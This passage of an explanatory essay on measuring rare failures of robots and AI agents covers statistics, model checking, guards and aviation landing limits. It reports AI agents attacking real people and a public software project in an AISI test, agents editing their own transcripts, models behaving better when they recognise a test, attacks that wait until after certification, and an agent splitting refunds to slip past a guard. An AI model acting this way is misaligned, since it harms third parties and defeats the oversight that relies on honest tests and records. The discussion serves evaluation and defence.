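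If the correlation between runs were 0.5, 1,200 runs would be worth about two independent ones by the formula given earlier. The whole episode is closer to a single observation of whether agents organise an attack together. To estimate how often they do, a tester would need to repeat the experiment many times with separate groups of agents.

Testers can look for dependence between runs by comparing batches. If runs are independent and 10% fail, the number of failures in batches of 100 should have a standard deviation of 3. One batch with no failures and another with 60 would point to a shared cause. The batches have to be isolated from each other, or the same influence could reach all of them and leave no difference between them. Testers can prevent dependence by separating the runs' storage, accounts and network access. If some contact remains, they can count independent clusters of runs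 instead of individual runs.

### Nineteen actions in 10 of 122 runs

The result also depends on what analysts count. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test in which agents based on seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code and AISI found no resulting harm.

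AISI counted 19 such actions, but one run can contain several, so dividing 19 by 122 does not give the probability that a run goes wrong. Counting the runs that went wrong is better than counting actions.

| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
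| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The overall share of 8.2% depends on how many runs each model received. With more Mythos 5 runs it would probably have been higher.

Even the intervals per run are probably too narrow. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, and that later agents found and reused accounts and files an earlier one had left. AISI doesn't state in its summary how many of the ten runs were independent.

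The intervals also apply only to AISI's settings. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. The 8.2% is therefore not an estimate for the models the public uses, or for other tasks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter internet controls and live monitoring, so the figure may no longer describe AISI's own tests either.

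Anthropic later replayed the most serious case from one saved point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Each figure is the probability of an attack once a run has reached that point. To get the rate for complete runs, a tester would have to multiply it by the probability of reaching that point, as in multilevel splitting.

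### False collisions

When failures are rare, even a small scoring error can produce more false failures than real ones. Suppose a robot collides in about 100 of a million runs, and an automatic detector catches every collision but also reports one in 0.1% of safe runs. The detector will report about 1,000 false collisions along with the 100 real ones, so the reported collision rate will be about 11 times the true rate.

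If the tester knows the detector's error rates, she can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real collisions that the detector reports. With 1,100 reports, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 1, the formula gives a collision rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the false-alarm rate were 0.11%, false alarms alone could account for all 1,100 reports. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 runs known to be safe.

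A person can more easily check all 1,100 reports. This removes the false alarms but does not find collisions that a less reliable detector has missed. If such a detector missed half of the collisions, a random sample of 1,000 unreported runs would include a missed collision only about 5% of the time. A switch in the robot's bumper would be a better check, because it is unlikely to miss the same collisions as a camera.

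Kaplan argues that a constant scoring bias largely cancels out when the tester compares a controller before and after a change, provided the judge can detect the change.

The controller must also be unable to edit its own record. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. Keeping a log that the agent cannot edit would prevent this.

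### Controllers that recognise a test

Tests can mislead, even when scored without error, if the controller behaves better in tests than in use. Suppose an agent issues an improper refund in 1% of real cases, but never when it recognises a test. The measured rate is 0.2% if it recognises 80% of test runs, and zero if it recognises all of them, however many runs are made.

Language models can often recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and measured how often each model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. This does not establish that models act on the difference.

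*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which removing models' awareness of the test reliably increased misbehaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar 2025 result from Anthropic. When researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals so that it mentioned less often that it was being tested, it became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

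The effect was smaller in some later work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that suppressing that model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic notes that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this in real use. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The evidence supports treating test awareness as a possible source of bias whose size varies between models and tasks, but it doesn't provide a general correction factor.

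Tests can also make a model look worse than it would in use, since a model may behave worse if it thinks its actions have no consequences. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated its real targets as simulated. But The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not fully explain the attacks.

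One check is to run the same tasks with and without a particular cue. Zhao and colleagues did this by telling an agent about the gate in its instructions. The agent abandoned 181 of 400 runs, significantly more than predicted from the logs of agents that didn't know about the gate. Testers can also build tests from records of real use and compare the results with behaviour monitored after release.

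### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A failure rate over random inputs is the wrong measure when someone chooses the inputs to cause a failure. Suppose a refund agent wrongly pays out on one ordinary message in a million. An attacker could still find a message that works half the time and send it repeatedly. In the earlier study, certain rewordings likewise made a harmful answer far more likely.

For attacks, the useful measure is the highest probability of success for an attacker with specified knowledge, access and number of attempts. A random sample may never contain the most effective message, so testers have skilled people or programs search for messages that work. A failed search is evidence only about attackers with similar skill and resources.

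### Attackers who wait for the certificate

Singh considers an attacker who already has access to a system, for example by altering the messages it receives. The attacker does nothing during the tests and starts only after the system has its certificate. The expected number of failures after certification is then

v · E[(n − S₀)₊].

Here v is the probability that a run under attack fails, n is the total number of runs, including test runs, and S₀ is the run at which an unattacked system receives its certificate. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, and E denotes the average. If certification always comes after run 10 of 40 and v is 0.9, the attacker can expect 27 failures.

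Until the certificate arrives, the attacked system produces the same observations as an unattacked one, so every test, however strict, is equally likely to pass either. If a test passes at least 95% of unattacked systems and then allows H uninspected runs, the attacker can expect to add at least 0.95 · H · (v − p) failures, where p is the failure rate without an attack. With 1,000 runs, v = 0.5 and p = 0.01, that is about 465 failures.

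The theorem applies only if an attacker can imitate normal behaviour completely, see when the certificate is issued and keep access afterwards, and if nobody can withdraw the certificate and nobody inspects the system once it is certified. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, so its importance depends on where they hold. An agent that reads messages from strangers gives attackers lasting access, but a robot on a closed network may not.

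Singh tested the attack on a simulated banking agent. He took 48 test histories that ended in a certificate and continued each with the same four tasks, with and without the attack. The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks that finished. In a simulation of cooperating robots, the attack led to commands that brought the robots too close together, though not necessarily into contact, in 34 of 36 runs after certification. This also happened in 9 of 40 runs without an attack.

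The attacker may not need to see the certificate. A language model directing the attack received only unreliable hints about whether the test was over. On average, it put the probability that it was past certification at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. There were 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 for a version that received meaningless hints. However, when Singh counted the runs without a usable outcome in the least favourable way, the interval for this increase included zero.

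Since no test before certification can stop such an attacker, Singh proposes a monitor that counts failures after certification and permanently stops the system if there are too many. Against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading, the monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. Much of the reduction came from stopping early, because the agent carried out only 12.21 of those tasks on average. Per task carried out, violations fell from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor needs trustworthy records of failures, and it can't undo harm done before it stops the system.

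## What other evidence can support a claim that a failure is rare enough?

A claim that a failure is rare can also rest on an exact calculation for a simplified model of the controller, a proof about which actions the controller's program can choose, or a separate guard that blocks dangerous actions. The calculation is only as accurate as the model, the proof doesn't cover faulty sensors, and the guard may fail in the same situations as the controller. Aviation regulators accept simulation backed by test flights as evidence for automatic landing, and they set much stricter limits on hazardous landings than on ordinary performance.

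### Calculating the probability instead of sampling it

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of a failure without simulated runs, which statistical model checking uses to estimate it. An engineer describes the controller and its surroundings as a finite set of states and assigns a probability to each step between them. Software then solves the resulting equations. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, the model is a Markov chain.

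So far, the warehouse robot has made one decision per encounter. Suppose instead that the obstacle stays in place, so the robot has to decide again after every wait. Three states are enough to model this: facing the obstacle, clear of it, and collided with it.

| Step from "facing the obstacle" | Action | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| To "clear" | Goes round or reverses | 0.6999 |
| Back to "facing the obstacle" | Waits | 0.30 |
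| To "collided" | Drives on | 0.0001 |

Let x be the probability that a robot facing the obstacle eventually hits it. It either drives on at once, or it waits and faces the same probability x again:

x = 0.0001 + 0.30x, so x = 0.0001/0.70 = 0.000143

That is 1 in 7,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a single decision. Each wait gives the robot another chance to drive on.

If the engineer does not know how long obstacles stay, she can use a Markov decision process, a model in which some choices are not assigned probabilities. The software then finds the lowest and highest failure probabilities over all the ways those choices could turn out. For the robot, this probability ranges from 1 in 10,000, if the obstacle always leaves during the first wait, to 1 in 7,000, if it never leaves.

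### A drone with 116 million states

*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) uses the model checker PRISM to analyse a model of a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. Each state records the drone's position, battery charge and current activity, the time, and the number of objects left to find. With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116,191,709 states. The drone had a probability between 0.6787 and 0.7610 of completing its mission, and between 0.0552 and 0.0628 of making an emergency landing.

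The times came from small simulations of single actions, such as approaching an object, but the model needed whole numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore allowed for each time being rounded either up or down, which is why the results are ranges.

Building the model took about 8 minutes and checking each property took 5 to 14 minutes, while 10,000 simulated runs would have taken more than two weeks. For a common outcome such as mission success, this comparison overstates the model's advantage, because about 460 runs, or some 15 hours of simulation, would give a confidence interval as narrow as the model's range. The advantage is much larger for rare failures, because calculation time depends mainly on the size of the model, not on how rare the failure is.

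### Exact for the model, not for the machine

The calculated probability is exact only if the model's structure and probabilities are right. If the tester's only evidence about driving on is 1,000 runs in which it never happened, the probability of driving on could be as high as 0.3%. That would raise the calculated collision probability from 0.014% to 0.43%.

The calculation is more useful when a rare failure consists of several common events that an analyst can measure. Suppose the robot collides exactly when its camera misses the obstacle in four images in a row, and it misses the obstacle in one image out of ten. If the misses are independent, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But successive images look alike, so one miss makes the next more likely. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.8³, or about 1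 in 20. Both calculations are exact, so the difference, a factor of about 500, comes entirely from the assumption about independence.

Automatic translation can prevent mistakes in writing the model. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe agents whose programs a computer can translate directly into PRISM models. The programmer must still supply the probability that a sensor reports an event or that an action succeeds. In their earlier *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016), one proof assumes that these events are independent, and another allows dependence if the programmer knows the conditional probabilities.

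Hoffmann and colleagues wanted a proven link between their model and the more detailed simulation before applying the results to the actual drone, but they had not yet proved one.

Large state spaces are the other obstacle. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with 8 headings and 10 speeds, has 800,000 possible states. Adding one person who can stand on any square multiplies this by 10,000, to 8 billion, and a second person brings it to 80 trillion. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. To keep a model of such a system manageable, engineers have to merge or leave out states, and they may leave out the one that leads to the failure.

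### Proving that a program never chooses a danger it knows about

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) examines agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans, without modelling the outside world in detail. A belief is information the program stores, such as "there is a person in this square", and it may be false.

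The usual safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". They aim to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes is unsafe. Their software runs the agent's actual program through every combination of inputs its sensors could report and checks the property on every path.

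One of their examples is a rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that it will actually find the person, they also had to assume that the sensors and motors are correct and that the person stays still.

A proof that a controller can never choose an unsafe action covers even rare actions that a test could miss. If a warehouse robot's program can choose to drive into an obstacle it has detected, the proof fails, even if the probability of that choice is only 0.0001. The engineer can then remove that action and repeat the check.

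But suppose the robot collides only because its camera misses one obstacle in 10,000. Its program never chooses to hit an obstacle it has detected, so the program passes the check, but the robot still collides once in 10,000 encounters. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident. A proof about the car's choices can rule out only the second kind of speeding.

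The method also needs beliefs and plans that software can read. A language model doesn't store them in that form, so engineers can't apply the proof to the model directly, but they can apply it to a simpler program that checks the model's actions.

### A guard between the controller and the motors

A deterministic guard checks each action against a fixed rule before the machine carries it out. For the warehouse robot, the guard could cut power to the wheels whenever a separate laser sensor detects something within half a metre ahead. For a refund agent, it could reject any payment larger than the price of the order.

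Suppose the robot issues a dangerous command in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the guard misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands. Multiplying the two rates gives one collision in ten million encounters. A fleet that meets 5,000 obstacles a day would have a collision about every five and a half years, instead of one every two days without the guard.

This multiplication assumes that the guard is no more likely to fail when the controller fails. The correct formula is

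collision rate = P(dangerous command) × P(guard misses it, given that the controller issued it).

Reflective film on a pallet could confuse both the camera and the laser. The next table shows what happens if some dangerous commands have a cause that also always defeats the guard, and the guard misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest.

| Share of dangerous commands with a shared cause | Collisions per million encounters | Average time between collisions in the fleet |
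|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5.5 years |
| 1% | 1.1 | 6 months |
| 10% | 10 | 20 days |
| All | 100 | 2 days |

A shared cause behind only 1% of the dangerous commands makes collisions eleven times as frequent.

To support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the tester needs about 3,000 dangerous commands with no miss. The robot would take 30 million encounters to issue that many on its own. If the robot drives on because of a random draw, she can force that draw so that every test run produces a dangerous command. If it drives on because the camera failed to detect the obstacle, she has to recreate the conditions that made the camera fail, since they may affect the laser too.

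A deterministic guard gives the same response to the same command and sensor readings. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore the share of a given mix of dangerous commands that gets through, not the chance that any one of them gets through on a given attempt. Repeating a blocked command doesn't help the controller, but a software agent that varies its commands may find one the guard allows. For example, an agent that can't refund $300 on a $200 order might refund $150 twice, so the guard has to check the total as well as each payment.

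Blocking an action also leaves open what the machine should do instead. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Stopping is usually an option for a warehouse robot, but not for an aircraft about to touch down.

### Separate limits for ordinary and hazardous landings

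The current US guidance for automatic landing in poor visibility is the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (May 2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's equivalent is *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022).

For usual performance, the FAA expects at least 95% of approaches that descend below 500 feet to end in a successful landing. In the rest, the aircraft may break off the landing and climb away, which is inconvenient but normally safe. Applicants demonstrate the 95% success rate with about 100 approaches in the aircraft.

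The limits for hazardous landings are far stricter. EASA gives two acceptable probabilities for each hazard, one for when conditions such as wind and landing weight vary as they would in service, and one for when one of those conditions stays at its worst value. The FAA's limits for the first case are the same.

| Hazard | Conditions vary normally | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touches down less than 200 feet past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
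| Touches down too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 2,700 feet) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 3,000 feet) |
| Outer wheels land more than 70 feet from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Landing exceeds the structural load limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

EASA adjusts the second limit when the condition at its worst is the wind.

The limits in the second column are needed because some serious dangers barely affect the average. Suppose an aircraft lands at its maximum weight once in 1,000 landings, and the probability of touching down too early on those landings is 5 × 10⁻⁴. This adds only 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the average probability, so the aircraft could still meet the first limit, but it would exceed the second by a factor of 50.

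The FAA applies a similar rule to satellite-based guidance. The hazard probabilities have to stay below 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁶ for a wing tip touching the ground, even when a fault has shifted the guidance. The applicant can't argue that such faults are rare, but can take credit for the probability that monitoring equipment detects them. This prevents an applicant from meeting the limits by multiplying the landing risk by a doubtful fault rate.

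Test flights alone can't establish these probabilities. EASA notes that manufacturers have typically flown about 100 landings. If none of those has an early touchdown, the upper bound on the probability of one is 3%, about 30,000 times the limit. Manufacturers therefore simulate landings in varying conditions and use the flights to check the simulation. With plain sampling, they would need about three million simulated landings without an early touchdown to show that the limit is met.

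Extrapolating from ordinary landings takes fewer runs but more assumptions. Suppose touchdown points follow a bell curve centred 1,450 feet past the threshold, which is 1,250 feet from each of the limits at 200 and 2,700 feet. With a standard deviation of 263 feet, the probability of landing beyond each limit is 10⁻⁶. If the true standard deviation is 7% larger, a typical error for an estimate from 100 landings, that probability is more than four times as high. A sample of 100 landings is also too small to check whether the bell curve still holds that far from the centre.

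The problem is greater when a pilot steers with guidance from a display, because nobody can fly millions of simulated landings by hand. The FAA says a new system of this kind typically needs at least 1,000 simulated and 100 actual landings. Even if none of the 1,000 goes wrong, they only support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, so the case for a rate of 10⁻⁶ requires some extrapolation.

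### What a study report must state

A manager deciding whether to deploy the warehouse robot needs more than its success rate. The report below uses the earlier record of 1,000 encounters and adds hypothetical details.

| Item | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Situations | Simulated encounters with one stationary obstacle in an empty, dry aisle; no people or wet floors |
| Version | Software 4.2, with the same settings and starting map in every run |
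| Sources of randomness | The robot's choice of action and the sensor noise; a new recorded seed for each run |
| Number of runs | 1,000 independent runs, with memory reset after each; none excluded |
| Summary | Went round in 62.7%, waited in 29.1%, reversed in 8.2%; median delay 4 seconds, mean 16.2 seconds |
| 95% confidence intervals | Going round: about 60% to 66%; mean delay: 15.1 to 17.2 seconds, if collisions are left out |
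| Failures counted | No collisions, where a collision is any contact with the obstacle |
| Zero-failure bound | 0.30% per encounter at 95% confidence |
| Expected exposure | 5,000 encounters a day, so the bound allows up to 15 collisions a day |

The tester should write down the conditions, the number of runs and the pass mark before the study starts. The FAA asks for this in the plan for testing landings with undetected guidance errors. The unit of exposure also has to match the claim. The FAA doesn't let applicants lower a failure probability by counting landings made without the system, and a warehouse shouldn't divide its collisions by hours when the robots were parked.

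Suppose the company will accept one collision a year. At 5,000 encounters a day, that is about one collision in 1.8 million encounters. The bound from these 1,000 runs is more than 5,000 times that rate. To show that collisions are rare enough using ordinary runs alone, the company would need to simulate about 5.5 million encounters without a collision.

If the company adds the guard and it blocks all of 3,000 dangerous commands, its miss rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the 0.30% bound on dangerous commands gives an upper limit of about five collisions a year. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the product is at least 90%. Extending the first study to 5,500 encounters without a dangerous command would lower the limit to about one collision a year.

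That is a thousandth of the encounters the company would need without a guard, plus the 3,000 guard tests. The report should describe how the tester produced those 3,000 commands. If she used only cardboard boxes and the robot's dangerous commands are triggered by pallets wrapped in reflective film, the 0.1% figure doesn't apply.
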